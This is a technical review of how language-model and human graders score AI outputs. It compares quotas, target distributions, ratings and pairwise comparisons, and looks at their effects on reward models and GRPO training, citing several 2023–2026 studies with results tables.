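No study appears to have tested whether a quota makes annotators' judgements of AI outputs more accurate. The closest example is *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), in which 35 people sorted 140 items about values into nine levels, with 8 items in each end level and 28 in the middle one. Language models ranked the same items, and software divided each ranking into levels of the same sizes. This makes it easier to compare which items people and models rank as most important. But because every sort has the same average by design, the comparison can't show whether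 models are more lenient than people.

Annotators usually score answers as they arrive, so they can't know whether the third answer belongs in the top 20 per cent of a batch they haven't finished. An annotator who has used up the top grades may mark a later answer down for that reason alone. An annotation project with quotas would need to let annotators change their grades before they finish the batch, just as people sorting 140 items can rearrange them.

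A fair test of quotas would have two groups of annotators rate the same answers, one with a quota and one without, and compare both sets of ratings with expert labels. It would also need to include batches with unusually many or few good answers, because average batches would not show the quota's main weakness.

### Target distributions for model graders

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, gave a model-based grading system the correct distribution of scores and measured how often its scores then matched those of experts. The test covered 86 descriptions of injured patients on a four-point scale, 500 school essays on a six-point scale and 500 products on a three-point scale.

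They compared two ways of using the distribution. In one, an automatic method rewrote the grader's prompt to bring its scores closer to the target. In the other, a system called Attune had GPT-4.1 compare a sample of the possible pairs and then looked for the scores with the lowest total penalty:

penalty = contradicted comparisons + items above target + items below target

A contradicted tie counts double. The last two terms are totals over all the score levels, so moving one item from an overfull level to an underfull one lowers the penalty by 2. The move is worth making if it contradicts only one win, but not if it contradicts three. Strong evidence can therefore override the target, so it is not a strict quota.

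| Method | Patients | Essays | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| Prompt rewritten to match the distribution | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Attune, without the distribution | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Attune, with the distribution | 58% | 61% | 64% |

Attune's accuracy on the essays more than tripled once it had the target distribution, which gave only about 4 per cent of them a 1 or a 2. Without the distribution, Attune did little better than the original prompt, probably because comparisons don't show where the essays belong on the scale. The original prompt matched the experts less often than random guessing on a six-point scale would, which suggests that most of its scores were in the wrong place.

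Results on the other tasks were mixed. Accuracy on the patients fell by 2 points with Attune, or about two patients, and the rewritten prompt did slightly worse on the products. Exact-match accuracy may also mean little for the patients, because the target put 38 per cent of them at level 3, so a grader that always answered 3 would have beaten the original prompt.

Part of the rewritten prompt's gain may not come from the distribution, because the version for patients also described which signs call for each score, which the original did not. Attune's results make the distribution's effect easier to isolate because only the target changed. But they measure exact matches, which depend on both placement and ordering, so they don't show whether the distribution improved the ordering.

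Chopra and colleagues took the distribution from the experts' own scores for the items being graded, which a developer would rarely have. Someone starting with unlabelled answers would have to estimate it from a sample. If 20 per cent of answers deserve the top grade, labelling 100 random answers usually gives an estimate within 8 percentage points of that figure. A quota based on that estimate could be 12 or 28 per cent, a larger error than random variation between batches of 100 usually causes.

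The experts who tried Attune disagreed about when a target is appropriate. Two thought it suited grading on a curve or choosing applicants for a fixed number of places. Three thought it was useful for exploring the data but objectionable in sensitive work such as deciding which patients need treatment first, where the number of urgent cases isn't fixed.

A grader that sees one answer at a time can't count the top grades it has already given, so stating a distribution in its prompt doesn't impose one. The grader can only treat the figures as a hint about what is usual. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compares prompts without a distribution, prompts with one, and prompts that add a warning about bunching scores in the middle. For the University of Nottingham, the prompt gives the distribution of earlier work as about 9 per cent in the top class, 50 per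 cent in the next, 38 per cent in the one below and 3 per cent in the Third class, with no fails.

These instructions may conflict. The grader is warned not to neglect the ends of the scale, but 88 per cent of the earlier marks fell in two neighbouring classes. Even a hint that works in one setting may not work in another, since the paper concludes that agreement with human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

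### Keeping a fixed share after scoring

A developer can collect the scores and keep the top 20 per cent without telling the grader about the quota. This works with any grader, produces exactly the right number of top grades and gives the grader no reason to change its criteria. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* found that matching the cut-off to the share of good papers changed which review method did best. Some training methods similarly normalise scores within a group of answers, which removes the group's average.

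A quota still needs a cut-off that falls between two different scores. When instructed to be tough, GPT-5-mini gave nearly three-quarters of the conference papers a 6. A conference that wanted to accept the best 27 per cent would have to choose most of them at random from that group, and you couldn't tell from the acceptance rate that it had done so. Probability-weighted scores or further comparisons within the tied group could make the selection less random.

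### Better answers and severe graders

A quota becomes misleading when the quality of the work changes. Suppose a new model raises the share of answers that deserve the top grade from 20 to 60 per cent. A 20 per cent quota gives the same number of top grades as before, so the developer sees no improvement, and two-thirds of the deserving answers miss out. If a fault then reduces the share to 5 per cent, at least three-quarters of the top grades are undeserved, and the developer sees no decline either.

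When a quota fixes the share of answers that get the top grade, that share can no longer show whether the answers are improving. Similarly, once most Harvard courses reach the cap on A's, the share of A's will not show whether students are learning more. A developer can still track improvement by mixing older answers of known quality into every batch. If answers that used to earn the top grade no longer do, the new work is probably better.

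A cap is meant to correct leniency, so it does not help with severe graders. A 20 per cent cap would not have affected Claude Opus 4.7, the harshest grader in the workplace audit, and an added instruction to give high scores sparingly could have made it even harsher.

Requiring each grader to accept exactly as many responses as the workers did would have corrected the acceptance rates of both Opus and the very lenient Llama 3.3 70B. The result would have been much more useful for Opus, because Llama gave almost every response the same score and chance would have decided most of its rejections.

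## The same items judged in different formats

Studies that use different formats usually differ in their graders and items too, so it is hard to tell what the format itself changed. A better test has the same items judged in both formats. In these tests, ratings and comparisons often disagree, though ties and ordinary inconsistency explain much of the disagreement. Results are mixed on whether comparison puts items in a better order.

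### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover ran an early test in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human annotators and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7 and chose the better of two answers, with ties allowed. About 80 per cent of the answers scored above the midpoint of 4. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 mostly gave a 5 or 6. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the answers were good, but they had no independent measure of quality that could rule out leniency.

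To compare the formats, they treated the answer with the higher rating as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table combines their results for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5.

| Result for the pair | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
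| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave different results for 59 per cent of the pairs when people judged them and 58 per cent when GPT-3.5 did. When people's results differed between formats, about three-quarters of the cases involved a tie in one format, and a quarter were reversals, where each format produced a different winner. Among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, people's choices conflicted in 34 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from chance.

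Ratings tied in 40.8 per cent of the pairs that people judged, and comparisons tied in 30.9 per cent. Both tied in 13.3 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 12.6 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Equal ratings were therefore almost no evidence that people comparing the answers would consider them equally good.

Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of this disagreement is between people rather than formats. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, and found that they matched 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons match 63.1 per cent of the time, so changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator. The format probably still had some effect, because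 the format test pooled three people's judgements on each side, which should be steadier than one person's.

Even the same person often gives a different verdict the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time overall, 74 per cent if they had first called it much better, and 59 per cent if they had called it slightly better.

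The choice of answers also affects how often formats conflict, because pairs that differ more in quality are easier to judge consistently. Wang and colleagues counted conflicts in the same way and found a rate of only 24 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was 28 per cent for GPT-4o and between 23 and 37 per cent for three Llama models. Their answers came from many models and covered every score level evenly, while Alpaca-7B wrote all the answers in the 2023 study.

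The problem remains when both settings use the same scale. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two answers shown side by side. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 per cent of 500 pairs.

### Each format favours answers chosen with it

If different answers do well in different formats, a model may look better when judged in the format of the feedback used to train it. Bansal and colleagues tested this with two reward models, one trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats.

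In direct comparisons, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9 per cent of the time. Choosing answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this by 5.3 percentage points, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively.

The 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to mean much with 553 instructions. People's judgements therefore suggest that comparisons favour a comparison-trained reward model, but not that ratings favour a ratings-trained one. Both effects are clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. With a different type of reward model, ratings favoured the ratings-trained version by 47.7 to 42.0 per cent, and comparisons favoured the comparison-trained version by 47.3 to 43.9 per cent.

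The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models in the same way, so the training method is not the cause. But in these checks GPT-3.5 both supplied the training data and judged the results. A reward model could have learnt GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format and then scored well because GPT-3.5 showed the same tendencies as a judge. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with stronger models.

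### Experts who judged paintings in both formats

Disagreement between formats doesn't show which one is more accurate. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at how well experts agreed with each other in each format. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique.

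The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, equivalent to an average rank correlation between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used the same number of judgements from each format. Otherwise, the number of judgements could have explained the difference, because for each quality an expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once.

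Experts can agree and still be wrong, but comparisons also did slightly better than ratings at separating paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality through discussion. The success rate was 92 per cent for comparisons and 86 per cent for ratings.

To put the results on the five-point scale, Zhao and colleagues used paintings that all the experts had rated similarly as anchors, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Scores from two ways of converting the comparisons differed by an average of 0.28 points without the anchors and 0.16 with them.

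### Five ways to score a conference paper

Comparison gave a model grader no such advantage in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), by Fan Huang and Hongyu Zhou. They selected 232 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025, with 30 papers at each score from 2 to 8 and the few available at 1, 9 and 10. The reference score for each paper was the average from its human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read only the titles and abstracts and judged the papers in five ways:

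- **Direct scoring:** the model scores one paper from 1 to 10.
- **Anchor scoring:** the model also sees the three most similar papers from the previous year, with their average review scores.
- **Group scoring:** the model sees five papers together and scores each from 1 to 10.
- **Elo:** the model compares random pairs, with each paper in about ten comparisons.
- **Swiss tournament:** the model compares pairs over eight rounds. The first round is random, and later rounds match papers with similar records of wins and losses.

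Elo ratings change after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the gap between the two papers' ratings. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, so the winner gains 16 points. A paper 400 points ahead has an expected result of 0.91, so it gains 3 points if it wins and drops 29 if it loses.

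| Procedure | Rank correlation with reviewers | Average difference from reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.422 | +2.13 |
| Anchor scoring | 0.369 | +2.51 |
| Group scoring | 0.388 | +1.98 |
| Elo | 0.410 | +0.67 |
| Swiss tournament | 0.080 | +0.04 |

Direct scoring and Elo ranked the papers about equally well, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between their correlations runs from −0.127 to 0.151, so a moderate advantage for either is possible. But with a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3 per cent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4 per cent. Direct scoring had given 97 per cent of all the papers a score between 6 and 8.

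One paper got a 1 from all three of its human reviewers but a 7 from direct scoring. It also got a 7 from anchor scoring, even though the three reference papers in the prompt averaged 3.7.

Inflation was smaller under Elo partly because of how Huang and Zhou converted the ratings. They stretched the results of both comparison methods to fill the scale, so that the lowest paper got a 1 and the highest a 10. The lowest paper would have got a 1 even if every paper in the batch had been excellent. This stretching pulls the average toward the middle, whatever the quality of the judgements. The Swiss tournament had the least inflation of all, even though its ranking of the papers was close to random.

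### Resetting the cut-off

To separate ordering from placement, Huang and Zhou ran direct scoring, Elo and the Swiss tournament on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had review scores. They then gave each procedure its own cut-off:

1. Work out the true rejection rate. Of the 8,655 papers that authors had not withdrawn, 59.5 per cent had an average review score below 6.
2. For each procedure, move the cut-off until the procedure rejects as close to 59.5 per cent of the papers as possible.
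3. Compare its decisions with those based on the review scores.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these decisions, because rejecting every paper would be right 59.5 per cent of the time. Huang and Zhou therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which takes account of agreement by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. After the reset, direct scoring made the right decision on 57.7 per cent of papers. Its scores were averages of three whole numbers, so many papers tied, and the closest possible rejection rate to the target was 62.4 per cent. If its decisions were unrelated to the reviewers', both would reject 37.1 per cent of the papers (0.624 × 0.595) and both would accept 15.2 per cent (0.376 × 0.405). Chance agreement is therefore about 52.4 per cent, and kappa is (0.577 −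 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or about 0.11.

| Procedure | Cut-off | Papers below 6 that it rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct scoring | Reset | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo | Reset | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament | 6 | 80.6% | 58.1% | 0.061 |
| Swiss tournament | Reset | 62.8% | 55.6% | 0.078 |
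| Reject every paper | – | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

Moving a cut-off can't change the order of the papers, so all of the improvement in direct scoring came from placing the cut-off better. Elo hardly changed because its cut-off was already close to the right place. After the reset, direct scoring was ahead of Elo by about 0.03 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.058), and it used 3 model calls per paper compared with Elo's 12.5.

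Direct scoring also did better than Elo with the same number of calls. On the 232 papers, the average of five direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the reviewers, compared with 0.410 for Elo. But with the cut-off at 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many scores Huang and Zhou averaged, because averaging reduces noise but not leniency.

None of the procedures was good enough to make decisions alone, and none was more accurate than rejecting every paper. A single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 when compared with the average of the paper's other reviewers. The task was harder than with the 232 papers because 61 per cent of all submissions had average scores between 5 and 7, close to the cut-off.

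### Limits of the reset and of the models

The reset, like a quota, requires an estimate of how many papers deserve rejection, so Huang and Zhou present it only as a way to find the cause of the errors.

They also repeated the original test on the 232 papers with two open models, which gave different results.

| Model | Inflation, direct scoring | Inflation, Elo | Rank correlation, direct scoring | Rank correlation, Elo |
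|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.13 | +0.67 | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.42 | +0.19 | −0.004 | 0.042 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.99 | +1.11 | 0.194 | 0.035 |

Comparing items did not reduce score inflation for GPT-OSS-120B, whose Swiss tournament scores were 3.82 points too high. Llama's Elo scores had about the right average but almost no relation to the reviewers' ranking. Changing the model affected the ranking at least as much as changing the procedure did.

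All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might detect differences between papers that these missed, and comparison could then be more useful. Huang and Zhou also updated the Elo ratings one comparison at a time, so the results depend on the order of the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once would have avoided this.

### Group scoring and citations

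As another measure of paper quality, Huang and Zhou collected citation counts in August 2026 for 126 of the 232 papers. Human review scores had the strongest rank correlation with citations, at 0.568. Group scoring came next at 0.380, followed by Elo at 0.308 and direct scoring at 0.238.

Only group scoring clearly added information beyond the human reviews. Among papers with similar review scores, its correlation with citations was still 0.304, while the correlations for Elo and direct scoring fell to 0.140 and 0.090, too low to distinguish from zero. Group scoring was also the only procedure with a significant correlation among accepted papers.

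This may mean that seeing several papers together helps a model identify which one will attract interest, even if it scores them all too high. The sample is small, though, and the result depends on how the groups are formed. At first, Huang and Zhou mostly grouped papers of nearly equal quality, and the rank correlation with reviewers was only about 0.1 to 0.16. Random groups raised it to 0.28–0.34 in single runs. Papers listed earlier in the prompt also tended to get higher scores, whatever their content.

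### Pairwise review judged by citations

An earlier study of the same conference strongly favoured comparison. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini make 3 million comparisons among 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. They gave it the main text as well as the abstracts, and turned its choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. For the rating method, three copies of GPT-4o mini reviewed each paper and a fourth combined the reviews into a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then used each method to accept as many papers as the conference had.

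| Method of selection | Average citations of accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 20.00 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |
| Ratings | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

This can be consistent with Huang and Zhou's results for several reasons. Most ratings in the 2025 study were about 6 or 7, while the conference accepted 31 per cent of papers. The cut-off probably fell among many papers with the same rating, so much of the selection would have been random. Direct scoring in the later study had fewer ties because it averaged three scores per paper. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether averaging would have improved their ratings.

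The 2025 study also used far more comparisons, about 840 per paper instead of 25. With only 1,000 comparisons in total, its selection was little better than random. The results improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and more slowly after that. The 3 million comparisons cost about $1,350. Huang and Zhou spent about $30 on their three procedures for a larger set of papers.

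The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues report that selecting papers by comparison picked 41 per cent of those the conference had accepted, while random choice would have picked 31 per cent. From their figures, kappa is about 0.14. Huang and Zhou got 0.118 for direct scoring and 0.095 for Elo after the reset, measured against the actual decisions on ICLR 2025 papers. Even millions of comparisons produced only slight agreement with human decisions, and comparison had its clearest advantage in predicting citations. Elo also predicted citations better than direct scoring in the later study, though with only 126 papers.

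Citations are an imperfect measure because they also depend on a paper's topic and its authors' reputation. The model also favoured certain topics and institutions when it compared papers in the 2025 study. Ten institutions produced 37.2 per cent of the papers that the model ranked highest, compared with 26.7 per cent of the human reviewers' top choices. The model accepted 12 per cent of papers on learning theory, while people accepted 50 per cent, and its top choices were more similar to other papers at the conference. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the ratings showed the same patterns, so the cause may be the model rather than the comparison format.

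### Choosing among a few answers

The number of ties also matters when a developer wants only the best of a few answers. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, choosing by comparison, which seldom produced ties, achieved 61.2 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice, while choosing by score achieved 21.1 per cent. Both figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

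With four answers to choose from, an incomplete set of comparisons still did much better than scores, at 51.3 against 20.7 per cent. But in a stricter test, Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 compare every pair and counted the extra tokens, and comparisons did worse than scores for both models. Results also varied widely between models. When five models scored four answers to each of about 500 prompts, their scores alone achieved between 18.6 and 69.4 per cent of the possible improvement.

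## What each format does to reward models and training

Developers can use a grader's judgements to fit a reward model or to train a chatbot directly. Either way, some of the grader's faults cancel out and others grow.

### Two losses for a reward model

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they match the judgements. With absolute scores, the usual loss is squared error:

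loss = (predicted score − annotator's score)²

With comparisons, it is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(s_winner − s_loser)))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the annotator's choice, so the loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Suppose annotators rated two answers 4 and 2, and also preferred the first.

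| Reward model's scores | Squared error, both answers | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6 and 4 (both 2 too high) | 8 | 0.13 |
| 3.2 and 2.8 (a fifth of the difference) | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| 3 and 3 (a tie) | 2 | 0.69 |

Adding 2 to both scores makes the squared error much worse but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss the same.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on the loss. If annotators rate everything 2 points too high, a reward model trained on their ratings with squared error learns to do the same, but one trained on their comparisons doesn't.

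A reward model trained with squared error on compressed ratings learns compressed scores. Comparisons avoid this only if the grader can detect the differences between answers. The compressing grader prefers an answer that is one point better only 55 per cent of the time, so 45 per cent of the labels for such pairs are wrong, and the Bradley–Terry loss also leads to a small score difference, about 0.2.

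Those errors are hard to average out because an answer in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison, whereas a chatbot leaderboard that Sun, Shen and Ton describe had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. The reward model therefore has to learn from features that many answers share.

When two answers get equal ratings, training with squared error teaches the reward model to score them alike. But the plain Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner. Developers can count a tie as half a win for each answer, but they often drop tied pairs, so the reward model never learns which differences don't matter.

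### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each on five-level scales. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

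The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three disagreed widely, and the 22 per cent that averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs.

The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on either the ratings or the comparisons, and tried two ways of using the strength of a preference. The first requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The second multiplies the pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, so stronger preferences count for more. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

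| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons without strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favour either format. Discarding preference strength lowered performance more than switching from ratings to comparisons did. The combination probably did best because the labels contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

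The same annotators gave both labels, one straight after the other, which may have made the formats look more alike than separate annotators would have. RewardBench also tests only how a model orders answers, and the two kinds of reward model differ much more in where their scores fall. Scores from the ratings model typically stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. Scores from the best comparison model, a refined version of the last one in the table, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that such a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

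Later work has not settled which format is better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many base models on ratings and on comparisons. Ratings did much better, though their lead was smaller with stronger models. The comparisons in that test apparently had no strength labels, and comparisons without them had also done worse than ratings in 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to the 2024 dataset, kept the strength-weighted loss for its own reward models.

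### Scores for answers to different prompts

A developer who wants the best 30 per cent of a large dataset has to compare answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to a single prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Squared error penalises such a shift.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small Qwen3 reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4, with four answers to each prompt. Some models learnt the full ratings, while others learnt only how each answer's rating differed from the average for its prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the second kind ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly, 76.1 per cent against 75.3. But when each kind selected the top 30 per cent of all answers, those selected by the full-rating models had human ratings 0.118 points higher (95 per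 cent interval 0.072 to 0.160). In a separate test with pairs of answers, training on full ratings beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points.

Reward models trained on comparisons still compare answers to different prompts better than their loss guarantees. Three of the six larger public models in the study were trained only on comparisons. All six picked answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random choice and 3.73 for perfect choice. Removing each prompt's typical score lowered the average rating of every model's picks, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained only on comparisons. Their scores must therefore have contained useful information about whole prompts, probably because a reward model applies what it learns about bad answers to every prompt.

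A cut-off is less dependable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the answers in half of one dataset kept 46 to 60 per cent in another. Some of that increase may be justified, since the second dataset's answers came from different sources. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found no sign that using the better scores to filter data produced a better chatbot.

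Another remedy is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. The shift for each prompt then no longer cancels, so the Bradley–Terry loss can correct it, although one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined. Sun, Shen and Ton argue on theoretical grounds that such comparisons can be more informative than same-prompt ones. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested three base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that cross-prompt comparisons made annotation more efficient in most cases.

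Comparing across prompts also brings back some leniency, since a grader who is generous to poems and strict with code will favour poems. The judgement may also be harder, because it isn't obvious whether a good poem is better than decent code.

### Group-relative training

A common way to train a chatbot on the scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The chatbot writes several answers to one prompt.
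2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The developer's software turns each score into a training signal, called an advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive signals more likely and answers with negative signals less likely.

The signal is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean subtracted | Final signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
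| 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8.25 | 0.43 | −0.25, −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 9, 2 | 3.75 | 3.03 | −1.75, −1.75, +5.25, −1.75 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

Some versions, including the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), calculate the standard deviation slightly differently. The signals are then −0.5 and +1.5, but the first two groups still get the same signals as each other.

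In the formula from the first section, subtracting the mean removes *a* if one grader scores the whole group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes *b*. GRPO therefore corrects both leniency and compression without human labels.

Subtracting the group's average score does not remove noise. If the four answers in the first row all deserve 8 and the 9 is a mistake, training still promotes the third answer as strongly as if it were seven points better than the others. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that after the subtraction, each answer keeps its own random error minus the group's average error. In a group of four with independent errors, this reduces the typical error by only 13 per cent. Any bonus for a confident tone also remains if only some of the answers have that tone.

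Ties have the opposite effect. A lenient grader that gives four different answers a 10 provides no signal. Probability-weighted scores would break the tie, but a group with scores of 8.00, 8.00, 8.01 and 8.00 gets the same signals as the first row of the table.

### Leaving out the division

Many GRPO programs divide by the standard deviation by default, according to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). Other methods, including Dr. GRPO, only subtract the mean or another baseline. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with other variants. Without the division, a one-point slip counts for a seventh as much as a seven-point difference. But compression then shrinks the signals again, so a grader with a *b* of 0.2 gives signals a fifth as large as one with a *b* of 1.

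Whether to keep the division seems to depend on how noisy the scores are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a chatbot with a Bradley–Terry style reward model, whose scores were dense and noisy. Leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the chatbot's answers. With rare but noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

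The division can also worsen placement without affecting ordering. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, using two scoring rules for its probabilities. Under both rules, the division made the probabilities worse, mainly by making them too extreme. The model's top forecast was right about as often with or without the division.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a real case of the one-point slip. A model recommended items and earned a reward based on the share of people who had named each one. With the division, an item named by one person in 40 could get as strong a signal as an item named by all 40. One training run broke down after about 850 steps. The division helped in another run that had a control on length, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

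### Win rates as rewards

A developer can replace the scores with comparisons. The grader compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the group that scored 8, 8, 9 and 8, the third answer wins all three of its comparisons. If the grader can declare ties and each tie counts as half a win, the other answers each get a reward of one third, and GRPO turns these rewards into exactly the signals in the table.

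Without ties, there is always a signal, even when all four answers are equally good, because four answers make six comparisons and six wins can't divide equally among four answers. If the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the signals are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the real differences. Win rates therefore prevent the loss of signal that bunched scores cause, but when the answers are equally good, the signal from forced choices is noise.

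The average win rate in a group is always one half, so training can't raise it, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Each answer still gets a signal to beat the others. If a developer adds win rates to an ordinary score and only subtracts the mean, the win rates get extra weight, which is a third more in a group of four.

### Training runs that compare formats

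In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that as they trained image generators, the scores kept rising while the images became too dark with one grader and too saturated with another. They attribute this to the division by a small standard deviation. The graders gave similar images nearly equal scores, and the division magnified the tiny differences.

Researchers trained the same image generator with either absolute scores or win rates, using 5,000 prompts and eight images per prompt. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check how well new images followed their prompts.

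| Reward in training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 |
| Absolute scores from HPSv2 | 58.77 |
| Absolute scores from HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 |
| Absolute scores from UnifiedReward | 63.62 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 |

Win rates also gave the best results on three measures of image quality not used in training. But the win rates came from a different grader, which reasons before it decides. A better grader could account for some or all of the 5.84-point gain over the best absolute scores.

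*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used the same grader for every format. The language model Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 1,000 user prompts, with eight answers to each, and another copy of the model graded the answers. The grader always gave scores from 0 to 10, but it saw one, two or three answers at a time depending on the format, and the researchers averaged each answer's scores. The pivot format compares every answer with one randomly chosen answer from the group. The table shows how often the trained models' answers won comparisons on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for differences in answer length.

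| Grader's task in training | Judged for each prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer at a time | 8 answers | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs with a pivot | 7 pairs, both orders | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 28 pairs, both orders | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Groups of three | 56 groups | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

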